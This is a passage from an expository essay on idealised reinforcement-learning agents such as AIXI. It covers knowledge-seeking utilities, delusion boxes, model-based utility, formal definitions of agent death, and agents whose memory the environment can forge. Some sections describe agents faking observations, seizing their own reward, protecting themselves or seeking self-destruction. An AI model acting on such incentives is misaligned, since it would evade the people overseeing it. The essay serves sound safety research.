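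This can happen with the lever machine if the agent can also toss a fair coin and observe the result. Whichever program is running the machine, each result has probability 1/2, so a toss halves the probability of the history. The agent's utility after one toss is −5/64, or about −0.078, which is better than the −0.106 it expects from the right lever, so it tosses the coin. Looking further ahead doesn't change this choice, because every toss multiplies the history's probability by 0.5, while the first pull of the right lever multiplies it by 0.68 on average and later pulls leave it unchanged. The agent therefore never pulls the lever or finds out which program is running the machine.

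In a sense, the agent is still eliminating hypotheses. A prior over deterministic programs represents a coin as many programs, each with its own fixed sequence of results, and every toss rules out half of them. But the surviving programs still predict different results for the next toss, and the tosses give the agent no information about the levers.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains the mistake by writing the probability of an observation $e$ as a sum over candidate environments $\nu$:

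$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the agent's confidence that $\nu$ is the true environment, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces $e$. An observation can be improbable because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environment is random. The 2011 utility function depends only on the total, so ignorance and randomness affect it in the same way.

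Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with one that measures how much the agent's beliefs change:

$$u = \text{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \text{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

$\text{Ent}$ is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which measures its uncertainty in bits. In the lever example, the agent starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.72 bits. Pulling the right lever once removes all of this uncertainty, while tossing the coin removes none because the agent already knows the coin is fair. A coin of unknown bias would be worth tossing for a while. Faked observations are still worthless because they don't change the agent's beliefs.

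Orseau and colleagues show that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI generally learns only about the actions it takes. The new agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Its observations in a trap would be predictable, since they would be the same whatever it did, but the agent gives them no value because they would teach it nothing.

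Experiments with approximate versions of these agents support the diagnosis. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the agents explored a 10-by-10 maze containing a dispenser that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time. In one version, the agents were uncertain only about the dispenser's location. Once the older agents found it, its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, and they stayed beside it. The new agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. When the agents also didn't know the maze's layout, the new one explored considerably more of it than the others.

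The older approach has another flaw, which does not depend on noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent with two actions and two equally likely environments. The first action returns an observation only a tenth of the time, but that observation identifies the environment. The second returns an observation half the time, but it reveals nothing about the environment. An agent that seeks entropy using these raw probabilities values the first action at about 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the uninformative action. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, because the first action is then worth one bit and the second is worth zero.

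### Would a knowledge-seeker be useful?

These repairs make the agent better at gathering knowledge, but they do not give people a way to tell it what to do. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents the agent's independence as an advantage, since it needs no teacher and its goal is "simply" to explore its whole world in the best way possible. In one of the maze experiments, the repaired agent soon found the reward dispenser, ignored it and kept exploring. By cycle 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. Ring and Orseau are right that such an agent behaves as designed, but only because its designers asked for nothing except knowledge.

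A knowledge-seeking agent's preferences could easily conflict with what people want. If a doctor already knew that a drug would cure a patient, giving it would teach the agent nothing, while an untested drug would be informative whether the patient recovered or died. People might try offering the agent information in exchange for work, such as sealed data that they hand over after it finishes a task. The agent could not fake the data, but it would have a reason to steal it.

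Thorough exploration can also be dangerous for the explorer. The repaired agent avoids traps that it can foresee, but it may not know which untried actions are traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment. They show that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that must never miss a better option has to keep testing actions that look bad, and in a dangerous world some of those actions are traps. This result weakens the case for thorough exploration as a goal in itself, although it concerns reward-seekers rather than knowledge-seekers.

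Later designs use knowledge-seeking as one part of an agent that pursues something else. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally seeks reward, but explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. Seeking reward makes the agent useful again, but also restores its incentive to fake the reward.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove an agent's opportunity to take over its own reward. They cite Ring and Orseau for the claim that AIXI would eventually do this, which they say prevents people from using it for arbitrary tasks. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase that reward. The more the agent expects to learn from exploring, the more likely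 it is to hand an episode over to a human mentor. It has only a finite amount to learn, so it hands over episodes less and less often.

### Utility based on a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the knowledge-seeking agent was too specialised, because designers need to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of the world according to that model. He takes the idea from his own motives. He cares how his dogs are, and when they are out of sight he judges this from what he believes about them.

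The agent chooses the single most probable program $q$ that explains its history. The program has internal states, and $z$ stands for one possible sequence of them. The agent's utility is an average over these sequences:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

In Hibbard's second example, the environment contains an on/off switch, which it sets to a random position every four cycles. The agent can observe the switch but can also overwrite the observation, so it has a simple delusion box. It scores 1 whenever its guess from the previous cycle matches the switch.

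An agent that scored itself by comparing its guess with its observation would overwrite the observation to match and get a perfect score. Hibbard's agent learned during training that the switch is separate from the observation. When it overwrote the observation for a cycle or two and then stopped, the old setting reappeared, so something other than the observation must have stored it. If the agent keeps watching the switch, it can predict the setting in three cycles out of four and has an even chance of guessing it in the other, for an average score of 0.875. Using the box would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

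Hibbard points out that this does not contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents calculate utility from observations alone. He acknowledges that two examples do not prove that every agent of this kind would avoid self-delusion. The random resets give the agent an incentive to keep observing. In a deterministic world, it would not need further observations once it had learned an accurate model.

The harder problem is connecting the utility function to the model. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so they must describe what they care about in a way that the agent can later match to part of its model. For example, Hibbard considers a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find both John Smith and his health in a model it built itself. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this exist and accepts that the match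 may fail. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the model must be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, like someone who may shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) suggest a way to keep using reward without making it the goal. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function that it has to learn. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its incentive to tamper with that evidence. The constraint is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading.

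Hibbard's examples deal with the delusion box but not with an environment that can destroy the agent. His result on self-modification assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's code. If it could, the agent with the switch would have a reason to protect itself, because it would average only 0.5 if it were rewritten as a simpleton that always made the same guess. But survival alone would not be enough to reach 0.875. The agent would still have to watch the switch and guess well, and it might accept some danger to do that.

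## What counts as death for an ideal agent?

For Ring and Orseau, an agent dies when its code changes so that it no longer pursues its utility function. Death could also mean losing the body, if an accident crushes the agent's sensors and motors but leaves its program running. Or it could mean that experience ends, because the agent receives no further observations. These three events usually happen together for a person, but they can happen separately in a formal model, and an agent that foresees one may be unable to foresee another.

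### The anvil

The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* records Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He argued that AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing how it computes.

Orseau told Muehlhauser in 2013 that even a dualistic agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its body, because its sensors and motors belong to the environment. In AIXI's case, some programs in the prior output a blank image and a reward of 0 at every cycle after the anvil falls. If these programs have enough weight, the agent expects no reward after dropping the anvil, so it doesn't drop it. It doesn't have to try the anvil first, since a lighter object that once broke its camera would be some evidence.

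The dualistic agent cannot foresee a change to its own reasoning. Orseau thought the traditional framework quite safe for an agent whose brain never breaks or ages and is immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. Without that immunity, the agent may come to compute differently than it assumes. Suppose a magnetic field would make its computer choose the worst action instead of the best. The agent would still assume that it will keep choosing the best action, so it would enter the field for a small reward.

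An anvil that lands on the computer is between these cases. AIXI might avoid it without understanding why, because it only has to predict that the rewards will stop. A blow that damages the computer without destroying it is harder to handle, because the agent would keep running with altered reasoning.

### Death as missing probability

Because some programs in AIXI's prior stop printing, the probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. No algorithm can weed these programs out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They call it the semimeasure loss:

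$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{o} \nu(o \mid ha)$$

Here $\nu$ is an environment, or a mixture of environments such as AIXI's prior. If three observations could follow an action, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.1. On this reading, the agent has a 10% chance of dying before it observes anything.

This is called death because the agent is a function from histories to actions, and each history it can respond to ends with an observation. If no observation comes, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again. The definition is also flexible, because for any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure that matches it.

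Martin and colleagues compare this with a more familiar way to model death, as a state that the agent can enter but never leave. They add an observation with a reward of 0 to the environment and give it the missing probability. Once the agent receives this observation, it receives no other. The probabilities now add up to 1, and the agent never stops receiving observations. Every policy has the same value as before, because the added terms in the sum all equal 0. An agent that maximises reward therefore behaves identically in the two environments. In the original environment, it treats death as worth 0 although its designers never specified that value.

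This result depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. The equations that Orseau and Ring use count each reward as it arrives, whether or not the environment ends later. An older definition of AIXI counts only the rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows the difference with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a reward of, say, 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the older definition, the first action is worth 0, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter recommend the version that counts every reward, mainly because a computer can approximate it more easily, and they decline to debate whether environments really end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 textbook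 Hutter co-wrote still uses the older definition.

### Rewards above and below zero

Adding the same amount to every reward normally does not change what an agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that it can change the behavior of an agent that can die. They consider an informed agent, which knows its true environment, and assume that at least one of its options has a value other than 0. This agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it if rewards cannot be negative, but takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative.

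Suppose an agent has ten cycles left and is choosing among three plans. The first is to pull a safe lever, which gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle. The second is to pull a risky lever, which gives 0.9 per cycle, but each pull has a 10% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The third is to press a switch that kills the agent immediately.

| Plan | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Every reward lowered by 1 | Every reward lowered by 1, and death also set to −1 per cycle |
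|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lever | 6.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Risky lever | 5.28 | −0.59 | −4.72 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | −10.00 |

With the original rewards, the agent pulls the safe lever, and the switch is its worst option. Lowering each reward by 1 reverses the order of the three plans, even though the agent is just as capable and the difference between the levers' rewards is unchanged. This happens because each plan loses one unit for every cycle that the agent expects to live, which is 10 for the safe lever, about 5.9 for the risky one and none for the switch. The remedy, shown in the last column, is to represent death explicitly and lower its reward along with the others. All three plans then lose 10, which restores the original order.

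The same arithmetic applies to Orseau and Ring's knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility, $-\rho(h)$, is never positive. In the earlier example, its two levers were worth about −0.156 and −0.106. A switch that ended all observations would be worth 0, so this agent would press it. Adding 1 to its utility doesn't change its choices when the probabilities sum to 1, but in this case it would make the switch the worst option.

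Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety device based on this effect. Designers could give an agent negative rewards, so that it destroys itself once it can work out how, before it improves itself into something dangerous. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent may get around. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to do so is a hard design problem.

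A delusion box would also weaken the device. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 could use it to fake a reward of 0 at every cycle, and would then have nothing to gain by dying. The designers would have to keep the highest possible reward below 0.

### Why survivors grow confident

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that in a safe environment, where the true risk is always 0, this estimate falls to 0 as AIXI learns. The estimate also falls in a risky environment, because AIXI considers the rival hypothesis that it is in a safe version of that environment, which they call the normalised environment. This version keeps the probabilities of the observations in the same proportions but rescales them to add up to 1. In the example with a loss of 0.1, the probabilities rise from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

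Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe twin gains weight relative to the true environment. Only the agent's death would be evidence against the safe twin, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

Suppose the agent initially thinks the two environments equally likely, and the true one kills it with probability 0.1 at every cycle.

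| Cycles survived | Probability the agent gives to the risky environment | Its estimate of the risk at the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The true risk is still 10% throughout. Martin and colleagues describe the result as counterintuitive, but the agent's reasoning is sound given its starting beliefs. If 2,000 such agents are split evenly between the two environments, then after 50 cycles all 1,000 in the safe environment are alive, along with about 5 in the risky one. A survivor is therefore right to put its chance of being in the risky environment at 0.5%. The few survivors that are in the risky environment badly underestimate their danger, but such long runs of luck are rare.

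A prior that favours the risky environment only delays the change. If the safe twin's program is 20 bits longer, the agent starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Surviving 132 cycles would make the odds even, and an agent in the risky environment has about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. Watching other robots being crushed wouldn't help the agent tell the two apart, since the safe twin differs only in that this agent's own observations never stop, and so predicts those sights equally well.

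Martin and colleagues also prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls to 0 in the limit, whatever the true risk. This is less alarming than it sounds, because under a constant risk of 10% the probability of surviving forever is zero, so no agent reaches the limit. An agent has a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if the true risk also shrinks towards 0, and then its estimate ends up correct. The overconfidence affects agents that have been lucky so far and are still in danger.

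These results apply to the actions AIXI actually takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. To become convinced that jumping was safe, AIXI would have to take risks and survive them. It never jumps, so its experience gives it no reason to favour the safe twin. It can therefore become sure that it will live forever without concluding that it is immortal.

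### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops printing may simply have failed to make a prediction. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the remaining 0.1 could belong to any of the three observations or be split among them, so the first observation could have any probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent therefore has a set of possible probability assignments, called a credal set, and needs a rule for choosing a plan given the whole set. They study a cautious rule that values each plan by the worst case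 in the set, which is calculated with a formula called a Choquet integral.

Suppose the three observations carry rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and no lower reward is possible. The agent has one cycle left.

| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Value | Value with every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.67 | −0.23 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| Ignore it and rescale the rest | 0.74 | −0.26 |

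The cautious agent assigns the missing 0.1 to the lowest possible reward, 0.2. Wyeth and Hutter prove that when the lowest possible reward is 0, this agent always arrives at the same value as one that treats the missing probability as death. The two differ when the rewards shift. Lowering every reward by 1 lowers the cautious agent's value by exactly 1, so its choices stay the same. In the ten-cycle example, it would rank the switch last both before and after the change, as in the last column of that table. The change from avoiding death to seeking it therefore depends on treating the missing probability as death and keeping death's value at 0.

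The cautious rule is also odd, because it can make an agent's choice depend on a reward that the agent never receives. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent chooses action 1. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, and the cautious agent assumes that it will receive at least that much at every step after the interaction ends. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent does that instead. If the designers added 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of always choosing action 2 would fall back to 2/3 and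 the agent would switch to action 1, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead ignore the silent programs and rescale the remaining probabilities, as in the last row of the table, but then it would never expect its experience to end. The cautious rule does have the technical advantage that a computer can approach a plan's value through ever higher estimates, at least for suitable utility functions. The death reading generally loses this property when rewards can be negative.

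They also extend AIXI to utility functions that score whole histories. Under the death reading, the designers have to decide how good each partial history would be if the agent died at the end of it. They could give a high score to one that ends after the agent has achieved its goal, so death would not have to be worth 0.

The missing probability probably includes both the agent's death and program failures unrelated to it. One program might simulate the agent's surroundings in detail and stop when the anvil falls, while another gets stuck in a loop for reasons unrelated to the agent. Both add to the missing probability in the same way, and another observation would rule out both.

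### Which death each model describes

The death state describes an agent that has lost its body but is still running. It keeps choosing actions, but they make no difference, and it sees the same thing forever. Semimeasure loss describes the end of experience. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent has no reason to prefer one to the other when the death state gives a reward of 0.

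Neither covers the change of code that Orseau and Ring had in mind. An agent that accepts the Simpleton Gambit keeps receiving observations, so no probability is missing and it is alive under Martin and colleagues' definition. By the survival agent's standard, the same event is death. The two standards also differ on whether death is final. An environment can restore code it has deleted, but an agent whose observations have ended can never act again. A standard based on code must also specify whether an exact copy running elsewhere is the same agent.

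Cohen and colleagues don't commit to one definition of "destruction" in their paper on curiosity. They suggest it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. Their proof works for both definitions because it shows that any event will eventually either happen to a sufficiently thorough explorer or become permanently unreachable for it.

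Meulemans and colleagues come closest to describing a computer that breaks down. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. If probability is missing from the predictions about the environment, the world may end, and if it is missing from the agent's policy, the agent may fail to produce its next action, which they interpret as its death. AIXI's prior can't have this second kind of gap because it predicts only the environment.

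## Can an agent trust a memory that the world can rewrite?

All the agents so far have had a perfect record of their past, even when the environment could destroy their code. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring drop this assumption. The agent's code is now safe, but at every cycle the environment replaces its memory with an entire history, which may be false and may have any length. The agent applies the usual value calculation to this history without suspecting that it might have been altered. Orseau and Ring compare the agent to people, who rarely suppose that their memories have been altered, although accidents, drugs and suggestion can all alter them.

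### Catching a forgery

Orseau and Ring call a record true if at cycle $t$ it contains exactly $t-1$ pairs of actions and observations, and each new record extends the previous one without changing it. Any other record is counterfeit. They also define a weaker property that the agent can check for itself. A record is consistent with the agent's policy if every action in it is the one the policy would have chosen, given the observations that came before.

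An agent can catch some forged memories by looking for actions it would not have taken. The agent with two levers and ten cycles left tries the right lever first and switches to the left one if it gets nothing. If its memory shows a right pull, a reward of 0 and then another right pull, the record must be false, because the agent would not have made the second pull. A more careful forger would show several right pulls, each with a reward of 1. The agent's policy would have produced those actions, so the agent would have no reason to suspect the record and would pull the right lever again, even if that lever really gives no reward. The observations alone cannot expose a forgery, because AIXI's prior includes a program for every finite sequence of observations. Even if an agent detects a forgery, it still doesn't know what really happened.

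Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can fake a long record of complicated behaviour without understanding the agent. It behaves normally for, say, ten cycles, then deletes the last five action-observation pairs from the record and changes the last remaining observation. In the shortened record, the agent has not yet responded to that observation, so every action still matches its policy. The environment then lets the record grow again and repeats the process. After 1,000 cycles, the record is about 500 pairs long and the environment has altered it about 100 times without leaving a trace. The environment has also seen how the agent responds to both versions of each changed observation, while the agent remembers only one, so the environment can learn more about the agent than the agent can detect.

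### An agent with a reliable clock

A trustworthy clock defeats this method, because a shortened record no longer matches the number of cycles that have passed. The forger has to replace memories instead of deleting them, and must work out what the agent would have done in a past that never happened. This is hard in principle, since environments in this model are programs and the ideal agent is incomputable. Orseau and Ring argue that it is still possible whenever the agent's behaviour eventually becomes simple.

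The argument starts with two environments, one in which the agent always observes 0 and one in which it always observes 1. A prediction-seeking agent makes a limited number of mistakes in each and then predicts perfectly. After some cycle $T$, a program can compute everything the agent does in either environment. There are finitely many actions before $T$, so the program can store them as a list. A third environment can therefore imitate the first for $T$ cycles and then rewrite the agent's whole memory at every cycle, alternating forever between a history of all zeros and a history of all ones. Each history has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken in the corresponding environment. The argument shows that such an environment exists, but not how to find the list of early actions.

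Reward-seeking agents are vulnerable to the same attack because in some environments they stop exploring and settle on a computable routine. Adding exploration may not protect them. To approach optimal behaviour, an agent has to spend a growing share of its time collecting reward. If a program can predict when the agent will do so, the forger can confine its changes to those times. Encrypting the record would help only if the environment gave the agent a way to write to its own memory, and the environment that always shows 0 does not.

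The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can alter its record only finitely many times before an inconsistency appears. Suppose a program could always predict this agent's actions. Then two environments could respond identically to the predicted actions but differently to some other action. The agent would never take that other action, so it would never find out which environment it was in. But Orseau had already shown that this agent eventually learns this in deterministic environments, so no program can always predict its actions.

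Orseau and Ring present this as an argument, not a proof. They note that a forger may not need to predict the agent if it can transform the true record into a false but consistent one, for example by exchanging certain symbols throughout. Swapping every 0 and 1 would fail, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out subtler transformations. The argument also seems to have a gap. It shows only that nobody can predict the agent at every moment, but a forger that changes only the latest observation has to predict just one action, the agent's response to the new version. It could therefore make infinitely many changes by predicting the agent at infinitely many moments, however rare. Even if the claim that there can be only finitely many alterations holds, it sets no upper limit on their number.

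Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a more realistic agent would have a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change, and a much larger vulnerable one. The secure memory would hold the secret key for a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from that key and a record. Without the key, a forger could not produce the right tag for a false record. But an old record would still have a valid tag, so the environment could restore it and erase everything recorded since. To prevent this, the secure memory would also need to hold a count of the cycles. Hibbard points out that the agent would then have a reason to protect its secure memory, whatever its goal.

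### When acting at random is the only way to win

An agent with an unreliable memory may also need to act unpredictably. Orseau and Ring prove this with an environment that follows three rules:

1. At cycle 1 it ignores the agent's action and returns an observation $o_0$, which carries a reward of 0 and becomes the agent's entire memory.
2. At cycle 2 it notes the agent's action, $a_2$, and returns $o_0$ again.
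3. At every later cycle it returns $o_0$ if the agent repeats $a_2$. If the agent does anything else, it returns $o_1$, which carries a reward of 1.

A deterministic agent always takes the same action when its memory is the same. It chose $a_2$ when its memory was $o_0$, and at cycle 3 its memory is $o_0$ again, so it repeats $a_2$ and gets no reward. This leaves it with the same memory at cycle 4 and every later cycle, so its average reward is 0 however intelligent it is.

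With two actions, an agent that tosses a coin at every cycle avoids $a_2$ half the time, so it averages 1/2. For a larger set of actions $A$, Orseau and Ring state that a uniformly random agent averages $1/|A|$, and Hibbard repeats the figure. This doesn't match their construction. The agent is rewarded for every action except one, so its average should be

$$1 - \frac{1}{|A|}$$

The two expressions agree only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the random agent averages 0.9, not 0.1. The published figure would be right for an environment that rewards a single action other than $a_2$. The theorem holds either way, since it only needs the random agent to average more than 0, and the corrected figure makes it stronger. As the number of actions grows, the gap between the two agents approaches 1, the largest the rewards allow, instead of shrinking towards 0.

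Some policies do better than tossing a fair coin. Suppose an agent with two actions, A and B, chooses A 99% of the time when its memory is $o_0$, and always chooses B when its memory is $o_1$. Most likely $a_2$ is A. The agent then eventually chooses B, sees $o_1$, and keeps choosing B for a reward of 1 at every cycle. If $a_2$ is B instead, its reward averages about 0.5. Its expected long-run average reward is therefore about 0.995. The agent needs only a little randomness to escape the state in which a deterministic agent is stuck.

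Orseau and Ring suggest that random policies may be necessary "in certain universes (perhaps our own)", a conclusion that cannot be reached within the usual framework for AIXI. They point to a similar result about partially observed decision problems, in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world. In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, described a world with two states that look identical. In each state, a different action earns 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the remaining action loses 1 and leaves it where it is. An agent that always takes the same action earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 every cycle. An agent that chooses by coin toss averages 0. Alternating between the actions does better, earning 1 every cycle after at most one loss, but the agent has to remember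 which action it took last.

Memory would solve Orseau and Ring's problem too, because an agent that remembered $a_2$ could avoid it and get the full reward from cycle 3 onward. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the general rule that a single agent may need to randomise if it forgets things it knew, but otherwise has no strict reason to, even if it cannot see everything.

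Their standard example is the absentminded driver, who passes a series of identical exits and cannot remember how many he has already passed. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give a version with three exits. Taking the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and taking either of the others is worth nothing. A driver who always makes the same choice gets at most 1. If he continues with probability $c$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

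$$c^3 + 10\,c^2(1-c)$$

This is highest at about 1.83, when $c$ is 20/27. A driver with a working memory gets 10. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference can be arbitrarily large in other problems. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Hibbard compares the theorem with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A player always loses if the opponent can predict their choices, but wins half the time by choosing at random. The comparison explains why unpredictability helps, but Orseau and Ring's environment only has to store one action and keep giving the agent the same memory, which doesn't require predicting the agent's choices.

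Alexander proves in *Private memory confers no advantage* that if an agent remembers all its past actions and observations, a private notebook that the environment cannot see makes no difference to what it can achieve. Alexander's proof depends on the agent's record being true, so it does not contradict Orseau and Ring's result. In their environment, the record is a single uninformative observation, and a private note of $a_2$ would raise a deterministic agent's average from 0 to 1. Alexander also remarks that the human hippocampus is not really private, since the outside world can observe or modify it.

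Random behaviour, however, makes forgeries harder to detect, because an agent that might have taken any action cannot reject a record for containing an action it would never have taken. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could check its past. They also note that the check would fail if the environment could change the agent's code, since a past version of the agent might have behaved differently.

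People who want to influence an agent could make use of its trust in its memory. Orseau and Ring suggest that altering memories might be a particularly effective way to change the behaviour of an advanced AI. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which developers test an AI system in simulation before deploying it. The test works only if the system cannot tell the simulation from the real world, so it must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before.

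### What to believe on finding a memory

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to decide what the memory is evidence for. It cannot even assume it knows the time. Orseau and Ring can still define the best policy from outside the agent, as the one with the highest expected utility from the first cycle onward, averaged over all environments. But this definition doesn't give the agent a probability for each environment given the memory it finds.

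If the agent tries to work this out for itself, it runs into a regress. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do when the next memory arrives. It will then see only the new memory, so it will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led there and what it would have done in each case. One of those earlier memories is the one it has now, so it has to know what it would do now, which is what it was trying to decide. AIXI avoids this problem because it knows its past for certain and only has to reason forward.

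Orseau and Ring begin with a simpler case, in which the agent takes no actions and each program $q$ just prints one memory after another. They define the probability of finding a memory $m$ at some unknown time as

$$\rho^{*}(m) = \sum_{q} w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

$w_q$ is the program's prior weight, $q_t$ is the memory it prints at cycle $t$, $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to that cycle, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of $\gamma_t$ over all cycles. Suppose the cycles have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program that prints $m$ at cycles 1 and 3 contributes 5/8 of its prior weight, and one that always prints $m$ contributes all of it. A program that goes through every possible memory in turn and reaches $m$ at cycle 10 contributes 1/1,024 of its prior weight. The cycle weights cannot all be equal, because equal weights on infinitely many cycles cannot have a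 finite total.

When the agent does act, Orseau and Ring stop the regress by counting every possible sequence of past actions equally:

$$\rho^{*}(m) = \sum_{q} w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t}\ \sum_{a_{1:t}\,:\,q(a_{1:t}) = m} \frac{\gamma_t}{|A|^{t}}$$

The inner sum covers the sequences of $t$ actions after which $q$ would produce the memory $m$. The formula treats the agent's past actions as if they had been random, so the agent no longer has to work out what it would have done.

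Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with three environments and two possible actions, 0 and 1. The copycat environment writes the agent's past actions into its memory. The static environment always shows the same memory. The print-ones environment shows a string of ones that grows by one each cycle. Orseau and Ring give the contributions as formulas. To compare them more easily, suppose that the memory is 20 bits long, the copycat and print-ones programs each have a prior weight of $2^{-5}$, and specifying the number 20 takes 8 bits. Each cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $t$. This is the closest that Orseau and Ring can get to weighting all cycles equally.

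| Environment | Contribution if the memory is a random string | Contribution if the memory is twenty ones |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | $2^{-33}$ | $2^{-33}$ |
| Static | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-8}$ |
| Print-ones | 0 | $2^{-13}$ |

A static environment needs about 20 bits to specify a random string but only about 8 to specify a string of twenty ones. The copycat program is short, but it adds little to the probability of either memory because it produces the right string only at cycle 20, and after only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences.

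The last column also shows that the formula ignores the agent's knowledge of its own policy, which the agent used to catch forgeries, because it counts all past actions equally. If the agent knew that it always chose 1, the copycat would be certain to show twenty ones at cycle 20, and the copycat's contribution would rise to $2^{-13}$, the same as that of the print-ones environment.

Orseau and Ring are cautious about the proposal. The time weights lower the probability of complex memories. Counting only the first time each environment produces a memory would make the weights unnecessary, but might not give the right probability. They think there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories.

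A closely related idea in physics and philosophy comes from Hutter (2009). *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* argues that a theory of a universe large enough to contain everything predicts nothing until it also specifies where the observer is. A complete theory therefore needs both parts. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), which combines Hutter's idea with Orseau and Ring's later embedded model, explains that the best complete theory minimises the total length of the two parts. If the weight of each cycle is $2^{-K(t)}$, the formula for the passive agent similarly favours a short total length. A program that lists every memory is very short, but the total also includes the bits needed to specify when the memory appears.

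### Memories stored in the world

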